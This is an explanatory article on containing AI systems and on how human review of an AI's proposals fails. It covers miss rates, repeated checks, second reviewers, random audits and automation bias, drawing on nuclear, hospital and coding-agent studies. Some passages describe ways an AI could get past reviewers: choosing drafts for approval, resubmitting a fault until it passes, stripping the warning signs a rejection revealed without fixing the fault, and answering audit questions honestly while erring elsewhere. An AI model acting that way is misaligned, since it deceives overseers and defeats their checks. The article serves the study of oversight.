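# Human error in AI containment: how people review an AI's proposals and where the checking fails

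## Why containing an AI leaves a person in charge of the exit

AI containment means confining an artificial intelligence so that it can affect the outside world only through channels that its operators allow. Operators are the people who set up, question and run the system. The barriers may be software that walls the AI off from the rest of a computer, a machine with no network connection, or rules about who may read its output. Containment is also called boxing or confinement, and Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, treat the three words as synonyms. They want containment because nobody can be sure in advance that a new and very capable AI has safe goals, and it has to run somewhere while people test it. During that time, the barriers should keep it from falsifying the tests or copying itself to other machines. They see containment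 as a tool for developing systems that would no longer need it, not as a long-term solution.

The simplest contained AI is an oracle, which only answers questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined this design at length in *Thinking inside the box*. They see no strong reason to treat human intelligence as a ceiling, and a system well above it could steer events toward goals that its makers got wrong. They find an oracle hard to control, even though it looks safer because it leaves all action to people, and they consider the human component the most vulnerable part of the arrangement.

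Operators could remove that weakness by closing every channel, but this would make the AI useless, since its value lies in outputs that people act on. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers considered building AI inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak. He concluded that a truly leakproof system is impossible, or at least pointless, because the AI must have some effect on people to be of any use or interest, and merely watching the simulation already lets information out. He also noted that the creators of such a world would presumably keep some means of giving the AI more access. The most important leak is therefore one that people open themselves. Chalmers still thought an imperfect seal was worth having for early systems, because it gives people time to observe them.

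Any useful containment therefore has an opening, and somebody decides which of the AI's outputs pass through it. A proposal is any output that a person must accept before it takes effect, such as an answer, a design, a piece of code or a command. The reviewer is the person who inspects a proposal and accepts or rejects it. In a small team, the reviewer may well be the operator too.

### One proposal from start to finish

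Armstrong and colleagues use the example of designing a bulldozer, which is helpful because bulldozers are well understood. Suppose an operator at a construction firm asks an oracle to design a bulldozer that moves more earth per litre of fuel than the firm's present model and that the firm's factory can build.

The oracle returns drawings, a parts list, control software for the engine and a few pages of explanation. The only thing that has changed so far is that one or two people have read them. Engineers then compare the drawings with tables of material strength, run the software in a simulator and try to work out why a hydraulic valve is in an unusual position. They check what they know how to check in the time the firm gives them, and the oracle's explanation influences where they look.

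The reviewer can then accept the design, reject it, or send it back with a further question, which starts another round and gives the oracle another chance to put text in front of a person. If the reviewer accepts, the factory builds the machine and drivers take it to a site. This last step, implementation, is the first point at which the output can hurt anyone, and people carry out all of it. The welders and drivers never saw the question or the inspection, so their reason to trust the machine is that it was approved. Trials of a prototype may still catch a fault that the engineers missed, if it is one that shows up in a trial.

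The bulldozer's steering could fail a year later even though every barrier held and the oracle stayed where the operators put it. The harm would come from a design that a person signed off on. A containment scheme can work perfectly and still let a faulty design through, so safety depends heavily on the people who decide what to approve.

### Four places where people go wrong

Inspection is the obvious place for a mistake. There are three others, and two of them come before the reviewer has seen anything.

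People first have to build the containment by choosing the software, configuring it and deciding which connections to cut. Babcock and colleagues checked the public records of security flaws for the common products that isolate one program from the rest of a computer. Every major product they looked at had had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years. The people who install these products can also make mistakes. If a flaw or a mistake leaves a channel open, even the most careful review of the AI's proposals won't protect it, because the review covers only the exit that people know about.

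Someone also has to choose the question. The firm in the example asked for fuel economy and for a machine its factory could make, but forgot to mention the safety of people standing behind the machine when it reverses. An honest oracle could answer that question exactly and produce a design with terrible rear visibility. This error is hard to catch later because a reviewer who compares the answer with the question will find that they match.

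Human error can enter at a third point, when a person judges the oracle's answer. Judging it is hard because people consult an oracle about things they can't easily work out themselves, so the reviewer often has less information about the proposal than the oracle does.

The last place is the daily work of running and monitoring the system, which continues for months after the main decisions have been made. Someone reads the logs, responds to alarms, installs updates and controls who enters the room. Babcock and colleagues discuss tripwires, which are alarms that shut the AI down when it seems to behave dangerously, but these help only if the people in charge set them sensibly. They also worry that untrained staff might come across messages from the AI in places no reviewer checks. Finally, they worry that if the containment is incompatible with researchers' tools or too irritating to configure,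 a researcher will eventually break an essential safeguard to get around a limitation and keep working.

A person is present at all four points on this list, which helps explain why Armstrong and colleagues rank the human component as the most vulnerable. A programmer can usually fix a software flaw in every copy, but there is no equivalent fix for a tired or hurried reviewer. The reviewer is also deliberately exposed to the AI's output, because the job is to read it. Babcock and colleagues cite the AI-box experiment, in which one person plays the AI and tries to talk another into releasing it, as evidence that human factors make containment difficult.

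This ranking rests on argument, since nobody has measured the parts against each other. In 2017 Babcock and colleagues would probably have ranked them differently. They saw encouraging progress on the human side, mainly from Yampolskiy's proposals to restrict what the AI may communicate, but said that essentially no work existed on stopping an advanced AI from tampering with data or hacking its way to the internet. The two views can be reconciled. If the barriers are weak, an AI can escape without going through a reviewer. As the barriers improve, a larger share of the remaining risk passes through the approved exit, where people are the main safeguard.

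### The same checkpoint in ordinary use

In 2012 this discussion was about hypothetical machines. Many people now use this arrangement at work, mostly with AI systems far less confined than an oracle. The term "agent" now means a language model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a web browser or command line. Many agents stop at certain steps and wait for a person to respond.

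Coding agents show the checkpoint in its smallest form. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, may by default read files without asking but needs approval to run most commands or change a file, according to Anthropic. In the mode that leaves these decisions to the user, a prompt shows the command and a short description of it, then asks whether to proceed. Anthropic's example is a command that runs a project's tests, with four possible replies: yes, yes and stop asking about commands of that form, yes and switch to an automatic mode, or no. The prompt is a light form of containment because the program around the model enforces the reply, so the model can't simply overrule it.

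Three of the four replies accept the proposal, and two of those three also reduce the number of later questions. A permanent approval for a command carries over to later sessions on the same project, so one keystroke can approve many proposals that the reviewer hasn't seen. In the automatic mode, a classifier (a program trained to sort actions into acceptable and unacceptable) reviews proposals in the person's place. A user who picks that mode still makes a decision about the exit, but only once for a whole class of cases.

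Approving finished code is the same checkpoint applied to a larger proposal. Kanchwala (2026), in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the company's cloud conference in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of its new code and that engineers approve it. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) put the share at 25% in 2024 and 50% in the autumn of 2025, and described engineers as supervising teams of agents instead of prompting for each piece of code. These are Google's own numbers, and "approved" can mean anything from a line-by-line reading to a glance, but they show how much now depends on approval at one large company. Pichai's own post about the conference, *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026), says businesses have gone from discussing whether they can build an agent to discussing how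 they can manage thousands of them.

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), then kept the 86 responses that concerned systems in actual or trial use. Of these systems, 74% rely on experts, operators or end users to check whether the outputs are correct.

Only 31 respondents answered the question behind the 74% figure, so it represents about 23 systems, and chance alone could move it by some fifteen points in either direction. The study's summary says that 74% "depend primarily" on human evaluation, but the question can't establish that because respondents could choose several methods, and 52% said they use a second AI model as a judge. The human evaluation also includes work done during development, before any live proposal exists. Another question in the same survey is closer to the checkpoint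 itself. Of 60 systems, 68% take no more than about ten steps before a person has to intervene, and 47% take fewer than five.

The interviews describe such interventions. At one firm, an agent diagnoses server problems and recommends fixes, which engineers carry out. This is almost exactly the oracle pattern, but without the concern about superintelligence. Human review of an AI's research also follows this pattern, though the evidence is thin. Pan and colleagues list an agent for scientific discovery among cases where complicated tasks tend to involve a human check. At other firms, people review only some of the responses. A judge model scores its confidence in each one, and experts review the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the rest. Reviewers may therefore never see an error in a response that the judge model scored with high confidence.

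The study also suggests that people still review agents' work partly because many tasks have no quick automatic test. Code is unusual because a computer can compile and test it within minutes. An agent that handles insurance approvals gets no such signal, and its makers learn of a mistake when it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's approval.

Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025 and warn against reading it as a fixed estimate of how common each practice is. Permission systems that use a classifier to review actions may have lowered the share since. But *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a later study of how practitioners evaluate products built on language models, found that they still rely heavily on their own intuition, user feedback and expert opinion, though they hope for automated evaluation.

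### Two ways to be wrong

A reviewer can err by accepting a harmful or wrong proposal, such as the bulldozer with the bad steering, or by rejecting a sound one, perhaps because a valve in an unfamiliar place looked suspicious. The miss rate is the share of harmful or wrong proposals that a reviewer accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound proposals that a reviewer rejects.

A reviewer can easily avoid missing any faults by rejecting everything, but then the AI is back in Chalmers's sealed world and useless. Accepting everything ensures that no good design is wasted, but it means nothing is checked. Real reviewers work somewhere in between, under uneven pressures. Colleagues notice a rejection the same afternoon because it stops their work, while a missed fault may take a year to come to light, or never do so.

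Human reviewers of business agents rejected completed tasks and passed failed ones in the same set of cases. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) compares human reviewers with a judge model at deciding whether an agent had completed its task. When the human reviewers marked a task as complete, they were right 51.3% of the time. They recognised 73.1% of the completed tasks and so wrongly rejected about 27%. Combined with their overall accuracy of 67.9%, these figures imply that they passed about 35% of the failed tasks. By the same arithmetic, the stricter judge model passed only about 13% of the failed tasks but rejected 46% of the successful ones.

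These figures cover only one agent, in a comparison of two settings, and have no confidence intervals. The correct answers also came from human review. The reviewers were grading finished work and could not stop it. Even so, they missed a third of the failures when their only task was to say whether the job was done.

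## How much protection a checkpoint gives: miss rates, repeated trials and second reviewers

To estimate how much harm will get through, an operator needs the miss rate, the number of proposals and the base rate, which is the share of all proposals submitted for review that are harmful or wrong. A reviewer who accepts a third of the bad proposals may be good enough for a firm that gets one bad proposal a year but far too unreliable if the firm gets one an hour.

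Call the base rate p, the miss rate m and the number of proposals N. A proposal causes harm through the approved exit only if it is bad and the reviewer accepts it. The first happens with probability p and the second, given the first, with probability m, so the chance of both is pm. Any single proposal therefore avoids this outcome with probability 1 − pm. If the proposals are independent of each other, all N avoid it with probability (1 − pm)^N. The chance that at least one bad proposal passes is what remains:

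1 − (1 − pm)^N

Suppose that one proposal in a thousand is bad, the reviewer misses one bad proposal in five, and 10,000 proposals come through. The chance that any given proposal is bad and passes, pm, is 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002, so the expected number of bad proposals that pass is 10,000 × 0.0002 = 2. The chance that no bad proposal passes is 0.9998^10,000, or about 14%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 86%.

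| Miss rate | Bad proposals expected to pass | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no review) | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 1% |

How much the reviewer in the second row helps depends on the kind of harm. If the bad proposals are ordinary bugs whose harm adds up, the reviewer prevents 80% of it. If a single bad proposal would be a disaster, the reviewer helps little, because the chance that at least one gets through only falls from near certainty to 86%. Reducing that chance to 1% takes a reviewer who catches 999 of every 1,000 bad proposals. The number of proposals matters just as much. At the original miss rate of 0.2, the chance that at least one bad proposal passes reaches 50% after about 3,500 proposals, which is five weeks of work for a team that approves a hundred a day.

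### What an acceptance is worth

The welders and drivers in the bulldozer example need a different number, namely how likely an accepted design is to be bad. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest here in the form of odds. If f is the false rejection rate, a bad proposal survives review with probability m and a sound one with probability 1 − f. So the odds that an accepted proposal is bad are:

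p / (1 − p) × m / (1 − f)

The first factor is the odds before review, which are 1 to 999 in the example. If the reviewer also rejects 5% of sound proposals, the second factor is 0.2 / 0.95, or about 0.21, and the odds fall to about 1 to 4,745. Of the 10,000 proposals, ten are bad and 9,990 are sound. The reviewer accepts two of the bad ones and about 9,490 of the sound ones, which gives the same odds.

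The second factor measures how strong an approval is as evidence. It equals 1 when the welders can learn nothing from an approval about whether the proposal is sound. This happens if the reviewer accepts everything or decides by tossing a coin, because either way bad and sound proposals are approved equally often.

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* reports results from human reviewers that show how much the base rate of failure matters. The results imply that about two thirds of the agent's tasks had failed, so the odds of failure before review were 2 to 1. Given the reviewers' error rates, their approval multiplied those odds by just under a half, which brought them down to about even. If only one task in a thousand had failed, the same error rates would have left about one failure in every 2,100 accepted tasks. An operator who sees few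 failures after approval therefore can't tell from that alone whether the reviewer is good or the AI rarely errs.

In the example with 10,000 proposals, the reviewer rejects about 508, of which eight are bad. Even with a false rejection rate of only 5%, the reviewer makes about 62 mistaken rejections for every bad proposal caught. The rarity of bad proposals may itself make the reviewer less attentive.

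### Why the miss rate moves

The miss rate m depends on the mix of bad proposals as well as on the reviewer, although the calculations so far treat it as a constant for each reviewer. Suppose an engineer misses 5% of plain faults, such as an axle that is too thin, and 65% of faults buried in the engine software. If three quarters of the bad designs have plain faults and the rest have software faults, the miss rate is 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.65 = 0.2. If the proportions are reversed, the same engineer, working with the same skill and care, has a miss rate of 0.5.

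Selection for approval pushes the mix in this direction. Suppose the AI drafts ten designs and submits the one that the reviewer is most likely to accept. This does little damage on questions that the AI can answer well, because most of the drafts are sound and the chosen one probably is too. The damage is greater on harder questions, where all ten drafts may be bad. If each bad draft has an independent 0.2 chance of getting past the reviewer, and the AI can predict the reviewer's verdict perfectly, the submitted draft passes unless the reviewer would have rejected all ten. Its chance of passing is therefore 1 − 0.8^10, or about 0.89. If the ten bad proposals in the running example all came from questions of this kind, about nine would pass instead of two.

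The real figure should lie between 0.2 and 0.89, because perfect prediction is an extreme assumption and ten drafts from one AI probably share many of their flaws. A selection rule that favours approval is enough to cause this effect, even if the AI has no intention to deceive, and training on human approval can apply such a rule over many rounds. An operator who measures the miss rate by planting random faults among the proposals will therefore get a figure that is too low for an AI whose outputs have gone through this selection.

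Resubmission has a similar effect. If a reviewer sends a bad proposal back and it returns with the fault still in it, the fault gets another chance to pass. With a fresh verdict each time and a miss rate of 0.2, the chance that it has passed is 1 − 0.8^3 = 49% after three rounds and 67% after five. Revision can also fix the fault, of course. If each rejection leads to a real repair with probability r, and there is no limit on the number of rounds, the chance that the fault eventually passes is:

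m / (1 − (1 − m)(1 − r))

This comes to one third when half of the rejections lead to a real repair, and to 71% when only one in ten does.

These numbers understate the protection from a reviewer who remembers the proposal and spots the same fault again. But they may overstate it for a reviewer who explains each rejection, because the AI learns from the explanation which signs revealed the fault. It can then remove those signs without fixing the fault. Operators can limit this by capping the number of rounds and showing the reviewer how many times a proposal has been resubmitted.

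### Testing the assumption of independence

The formula with the exponent N assumes that p and m stay the same, that one bad proposal doesn't make another more likely, and that bad proposals don't tend to turn up where the reviewer is more likely to miss them. Real work probably violates all of these assumptions. Relaxing them one at a time in the running example shows which violations matter.

Bad proposals can arrive in groups. An AI that has misunderstood one part of a program may make the same mistake in ten changes, and a reviewer who misses it once will probably miss it every time. Suppose the 10,000 proposals come in 1,000 batches of ten, one batch in a thousand is entirely bad, and the reviewer either catches or misses the whole batch. The expected number of bad proposals that pass is still two, but the chance that at least one passes drops from 86% to 18%. When a bad batch does pass,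 all ten of its proposals pass.

Differences between reviewers have a milder effect. Suppose one person reviews all 10,000 proposals and, as far as the operator knows, is equally likely to have a miss rate of 0.05 or 0.35. The average miss rate is still 0.2, and the expected number of misses is still two. The chance of at least one miss is 39% with the better reviewer and 97% with the worse one, for an average of 68%.

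The third violation is the dangerous one. Suppose half of the proposals are easy to review and half are hard. Of the easy ones, 0.02% are bad, and the reviewer misses 5% of those. Of the hard ones, 0.18% are bad, and the reviewer misses 35%. The base rate is still one in a thousand, and a test with planted faults spread evenly over easy and hard proposals would still give a miss rate of 20%. But the expected number of bad proposals that pass is 3.2, and the chance that at least one passes is 96%. This pattern seems likely in practice, since problems that are hard for the AI to solve will often be hard for a person to check.

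So the expected number of passes is more robust than the chance of at least one pass. Batches and uneven reviewers can greatly change that chance, but they don't affect the expected number. The calculation of the expected number does fail when difficulty raises both the base rate and the miss rate.

### Adding a second reviewer

One remedy is to have two people inspect each proposal and to accept it only if both approve. If each misses 10% of bad proposals, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same one only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. But two engineers with the same training, reading the same explanation from the same oracle, will tend to overlook the same things, so the actual rate is likely to be higher.

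Nuclear engineers have tried to quantify this problem for more than forty years. Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which Swain and Guttmann completed in 1983, gives methods for assessing human error in nuclear plants, along with estimated error probabilities. In its Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), analysts assign pairs of tasks to one of five levels of dependence, based on how closely the tasks are related in function, place and time.

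Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that one expression covers all five levels. If k is the probability that the second person fails when working independently, and a is the degree of dependence, then the probability that the second fails after the first has failed is:

a + (1 − a)k

This can be read as the second reviewer repeating the first one's mistake with probability a, and otherwise judging independently. The table shows the results for two reviewers who each have a miss rate of 0.1.

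| Dependence | Weight a | Second reviewer's miss rate after the first has missed | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Low | 1/20 | 0.145 | 0.015 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 0.23 | 0.023 |
| High | 1/2 | 0.55 | 0.055 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |

Moderate dependence more than doubles the joint miss rate compared with independence. High dependence makes it five and a half times as large, and the second reviewer then catches less than half of what the first one missed. Hiring a better second reviewer has limited benefit, because at high dependence even someone who never misses anything when working independently will repeat half of the first reviewer's misses.

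The handbook also estimates the probability that a checker misses another person's error, at 0.1 for a routine check with written materials and 0.2 for one without them. For a second checker on a routine task the estimate is 0.5, and the handbook counts no benefit from checkers beyond the second. The 0.5 is close to the 0.55 in the table, so the handbook in effect treats an ordinary second check as highly dependent on the first.

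In the running example, the reviewer has a miss rate of 0.2. Adding a fully independent second reviewer with the same miss rate would cut the expected number of bad proposals that pass from 2 to 0.4, and the chance that at least one passes from 86% to 33%. With high dependence between the two reviewers, the expected number is 1.2 and the chance is 70%. A second reviewer also adds mistaken rejections. If either reviewer can block a proposal and each wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones, together they can reject nearly 10%.

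Yang and Park point out that the handbook assigned the weights without a documented technical basis and recommended revising them as data became available. The field has kept using them unchanged. The exact values of 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 are therefore conventions. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has since published a model that draws on cognitive science and traces how a first failure changes the situation for the actions that follow.

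Yang and Park's own attempt to estimate the weights from data is preliminary. They used records of student operators who raised the power of a simulated reactor from 2% to 50%, and counted how often a student who failed one step also failed a particular later one. The estimated dependence ranged from about 20% to 100% across eight pairs of steps. Each estimate rests on 12 to 16 students, of whom only one or two failed both steps.

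They also assumed that a student unaffected by earlier mistakes would fail a step only once in a thousand attempts. They took this value from another method because they thought earlier steps had influenced every failure rate in their own data. The assumption attributes almost every joint failure to dependence. In one pair of steps, students failed the later step in about a third of all trials. Using that rate as the independent one would lower the estimate of dependence for the pair from 53% to about 30%. The data also cover only one person's successive actions, so they don't show how often a second person repeats the first one's mistake.

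### What happened when hospitals tried it

More direct evidence comes from hospitals, many of which require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. Safety guidance usually recommends an independent double-check, in which each nurse checks the details without hearing the other's result. The alternative is a primed check, in which the first nurse says something like "this is five milligrams of morphine" and the second looks for confirmation.

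*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) describes a randomised simulation trial with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. The researchers planted errors in the medication sets and ran 41 two-hour sessions, each with a pair of nurses who used both single checking and independent double checking in random order. The nurses gave 1,160 doses, with 640 opportunities to detect an error. They caught 66.3% of the errors with single checking and 77.7% with double checking.

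These results allow a rough test of the formulas. A single check missed 33.7% of the errors. If two checks were independent, they would both miss 0.337 × 0.337, or about 11%, and so catch about 89%. The handbook's formula for high dependence predicts 77.5%, almost exactly what the trial found. The close match is partly luck, since the confidence interval for double-checking runs from 72.9% to 81.9%. But the whole interval is below the 89% expected from independent checks, even though the nurses were told to check separately.

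Shared blind spots are only one possible reason for the shortfall. The researchers also found social loafing, meaning that people put in less effort when they work in a group. Nurses with less than five years of experience detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when acting as the first of two checkers. If the first reviewer performs worse, the pair catches fewer errors even when the two people's misses are independent. The handbook's formulas leave this effect out because they use a fixed error rate for each person.

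The benefit of double-checking depended heavily on experience. Experienced nurses went from 63.2% with single checks to 82.5% with double-checks, close to the 86% expected if the two checks were independent. Early-career nurses went from 73.0% to 67.0%, a change small enough to be due to chance, so a second checker gave them no measurable protection. Across all the nurses, double-checking took about five extra minutes per medication set.

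Outside simulations, the second check is seldom independent. Observers in a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses through 5,140 doses over 22 weeks in 2016. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses and explained step by step how to do one. The nurses did an independent check for 36 of those 3,563 doses, or 1%, and a primed check for another 92.5%. Doses that got the required double-check had 72 errors per 100, compared with 71 where nurses skipped or didn't finish it.

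Double-checking was linked to fewer errors when it was optional. Nurses chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses that didn't require it, and those had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest. The difference remained after adjusting for patient, nurse and ward characteristics. The checks weren't randomly assigned, so the nurses who asked for one may have been more careful in other ways. But a second opinion probably helps more when someone asks for it because something seems odd than when a rule requires it.

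Older research doesn't settle whether double-checking reduces errors. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found thirteen studies of very uneven quality. Of the two good ones that compared error rates, one found significantly fewer errors with double-checking and the other found no significant difference overall. The second study was a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses. In it, 33% of the double-checking pairs caught a wrong dose, compared with 9% of the single-checking pairs, and all of the double-checking pairs caught a wrong drug, compared with 54% of the single-checking pairs. However, the two groups handled different drugs, which may explain part of the gap.

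Two further simulations show how checks fail. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses could still have stopped 29 errors at the double-check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that contained the mistake and didn't recognise it as wrong. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants completed a median of one of the seven items in a double-check. They checked the dose more often than any other item, but fewer than half did even that. Better discipline could get people to complete checks they would otherwise skip, but it won't help someone who looks at a mistake and doesn't recognise it.

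*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, another systematic review, lists reasons nurses skip or shorten the procedure, including interruptions, heavy workloads, having no second nurse nearby and believing the risk is low. According to the review, a record of a completed check doesn't establish that anyone checked independently. An approval log with two names on it doesn't establish this either.

Reviewing an AI's proposals is likely to be harder than checking medication. A nurse can compare the syringe with a written order, but a reviewer of a new bulldozer design has no correct version to compare it with. The medication errors in these studies were also either honest mistakes or planted at random, so no process had selected them for their ability to get past a nurse.

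The EU's AI Act nevertheless requires a second reviewer for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by camera. Under Article 14, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems, whoever uses such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

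The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the high-risk duties, and the date for this category is now 2 December 2027. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. How much protection the rule gives will depend largely on how people apply the word "separately". If the second person sees the first one's verdict before looking at the face, that verdict primes their own. The Sydney figures suggest that busy people drift into working this way even when a written policy forbids it.

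### Auditing answers at random

Operators can also examine a sample of the AI's answers much more thoroughly than a daily reviewer could. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion paper to *Thinking inside the box*, proposes this for oracles. The operators ask only questions that people could solve themselves, given enough time. After the oracle has answered, they pick perhaps a thousand of the answers at random and test those exhaustively.

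The order of these steps is essential because an oracle that could identify test questions chosen in advance might answer those honestly and the others differently. Choosing them at random after the oracle has answered prevents this. The paper also argues that the risk of getting caught would push the oracle towards better behaviour on every question.

Suppose all thousand answers are correct. If the true error rate is q, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − q)^1,000. This chance falls to 5% when q is about 0.003, which is the usual 95% bound. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.3% of the oracle's answers are wrong. Dividing three by the number of error-free checks gives approximately the same bound.

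The paper says that this would give a pretty good estimate of the oracle's trustworthiness "no matter how many questions we asked". That is right for the error rate, but the number of errors grows with the number of questions. At an error rate of 0.3%, an oracle that answers 10,000 questions could give 30 bad answers. The operators would need about 3,000 clean checks to lower the bound to one in a thousand, and about 30,000 to lower it to one in ten thousand. By then they would be solving most of the problems themselves. If one engineer needs a week to test a bulldozer design exhaustively, even the first thousand checks would take about twenty years.

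The bound also assumes that the auditors never make a mistake. If they miss one bad answer in five, a thousand clean checks still allow an error rate of up to about 0.37%.

Rare, deliberate errors are the hardest to catch. If an oracle gives one harmful answer in 10,000, at the moment when it would do the most damage, that answer has a 90% chance of escaping a random audit of a thousand answers. If ten of the 10,000 were harmful, the audit would find at least one about 65% of the time. People could already have acted on a harmful answer by then, so operators would have to hold back the whole batch until the audit was finished. Auditors also can't test answers to questions that people can't solve, so an oracle that behaved badly only on those questions would pass every audit.

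The same paper suggests putting one question to several somewhat different oracles that can't communicate with each other. A lie would then work only if all of them happened to tell the same one. The calculation is the same as for a second human reviewer, and it depends just as heavily on independence. Oracles with similar training could give the same wrong answer without any coordination, and the reviewer would take their agreement as confirmation. The paper concludes that random testing, comparison between oracles and similar checks are "probably too uncertain to rely on".

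## What a long stream of approvals does to attention

A programmer who supervises a coding agent may answer a hundred requests in a day, and may answer the last ones less carefully than the first. This decline is usually called approval fatigue. The calculations so far mostly left it out, because they treated a reviewer's miss rate as fixed.

Psychologists have documented three effects that could cause careless approvals. Attention fades during a long watch, people miss things that rarely occur, and they defer to a machine that is usually right. A break can restore attention, but it doesn't make faults more common or people less trusting of the machine, so the best remedy depends on which effect is responsible.

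### Attention fades during a long watch

During the Second World War, the British air force wanted to know how long a radar operator could watch for submarines before performance declined. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test for this and published the results in 1948, in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*. People spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face, one small step each second. Twelve times in each half hour, the pointer jumped two steps at once, and the person had to press a key. They missed roughly 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour.

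The watchers knew exactly what to look for and had no other work, so the test shows that time alone can reduce detection. Most of the loss had occurred by the second half hour. Mackworth also found that people who alternated half-hours of watching and rest kept up their early performance.

Mackworth's result makes a decline in attention over a long session plausible, but his percentages don't carry over to approvals. A double jump is over in a second, whereas a permission prompt stays on the screen until somebody answers it, so a reviewer whose mind has wandered can still read the command properly.

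### Rare faults are easier to miss

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it rarely appears, as Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner found in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent objects in images that resembled airport baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The tools were no harder to see when they were rare, but people gave up searching sooner because they had got used to finding nothing.

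Giving up early is partly a sensible response to the odds. Suppose one command in a thousand is dangerous, and a reviewer notices a sign that is fifty times as common in dangerous commands as in safe ones. The odds that the command is dangerous are still only 50 to 999, or about 1 to 20. If the reviewer rejects every command with that sign, about 95% of the rejected commands will be safe, and colleagues will complain. Rejecting them all can still be the right policy if a dangerous command would do enough damage, but reviewers learn the opposite from everyday experience.

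Reviewing an AI's proposals differs from screening baggage images because the reviewer reads text and often has no single object to look for. Harmful proposals may also be much rarer than one in a hundred, and the 2005 experiment doesn't show how much further the miss rate would rise in that case.

### Deferring to a machine that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants. Reviewers don't have to be tired to show it, so it could affect how they check the first request of the morning as much as the last.

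The best recent evidence comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers gave half of the physicians unaltered recommendations and the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

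Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%, a gap of 18.3 points after adjustment. The second group's advice contained errors in only half of the cases. If these physicians did as well as the first group on the other half, their accuracy on the flawed cases was about 37 points lower. Using the AI was optional, but about 70% of the participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

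The trial had no group that worked without AI, so some of the gap may reflect help the second group didn't get rather than harm from following bad advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, recorded each person's answer before and after the AI's feedback, which helps separate the two effects. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). Wrong advice did make people less accurate than they were alone, but most of the 18-point difference between good and bad advice came from the benefit of good advice.

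An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers the share fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%, but they still rated most of the mammograms with wrong suggestions incorrectly.

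People use some judgment when a machine gives them a recommendation. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of the medical literature, found that participants agreed with wrong recommendations less often than with correct ones, and that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to be misled. But the experiments contained many errors, so participants had far more chances to become suspicious than someone using a coding agent that goes dangerously wrong once in a thousand commands.

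### Anthropic planted a dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports an experiment measuring how people respond to a dangerous request in Claude Code, as part of the case for a new default. Unless the user had already chosen another default, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, with a classifier reviewing commands in the user's place.

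Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own code or real projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

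The testers stopped the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that the classifier had allowed. That leaves 137 commands that both blocked and 110 that both allowed.

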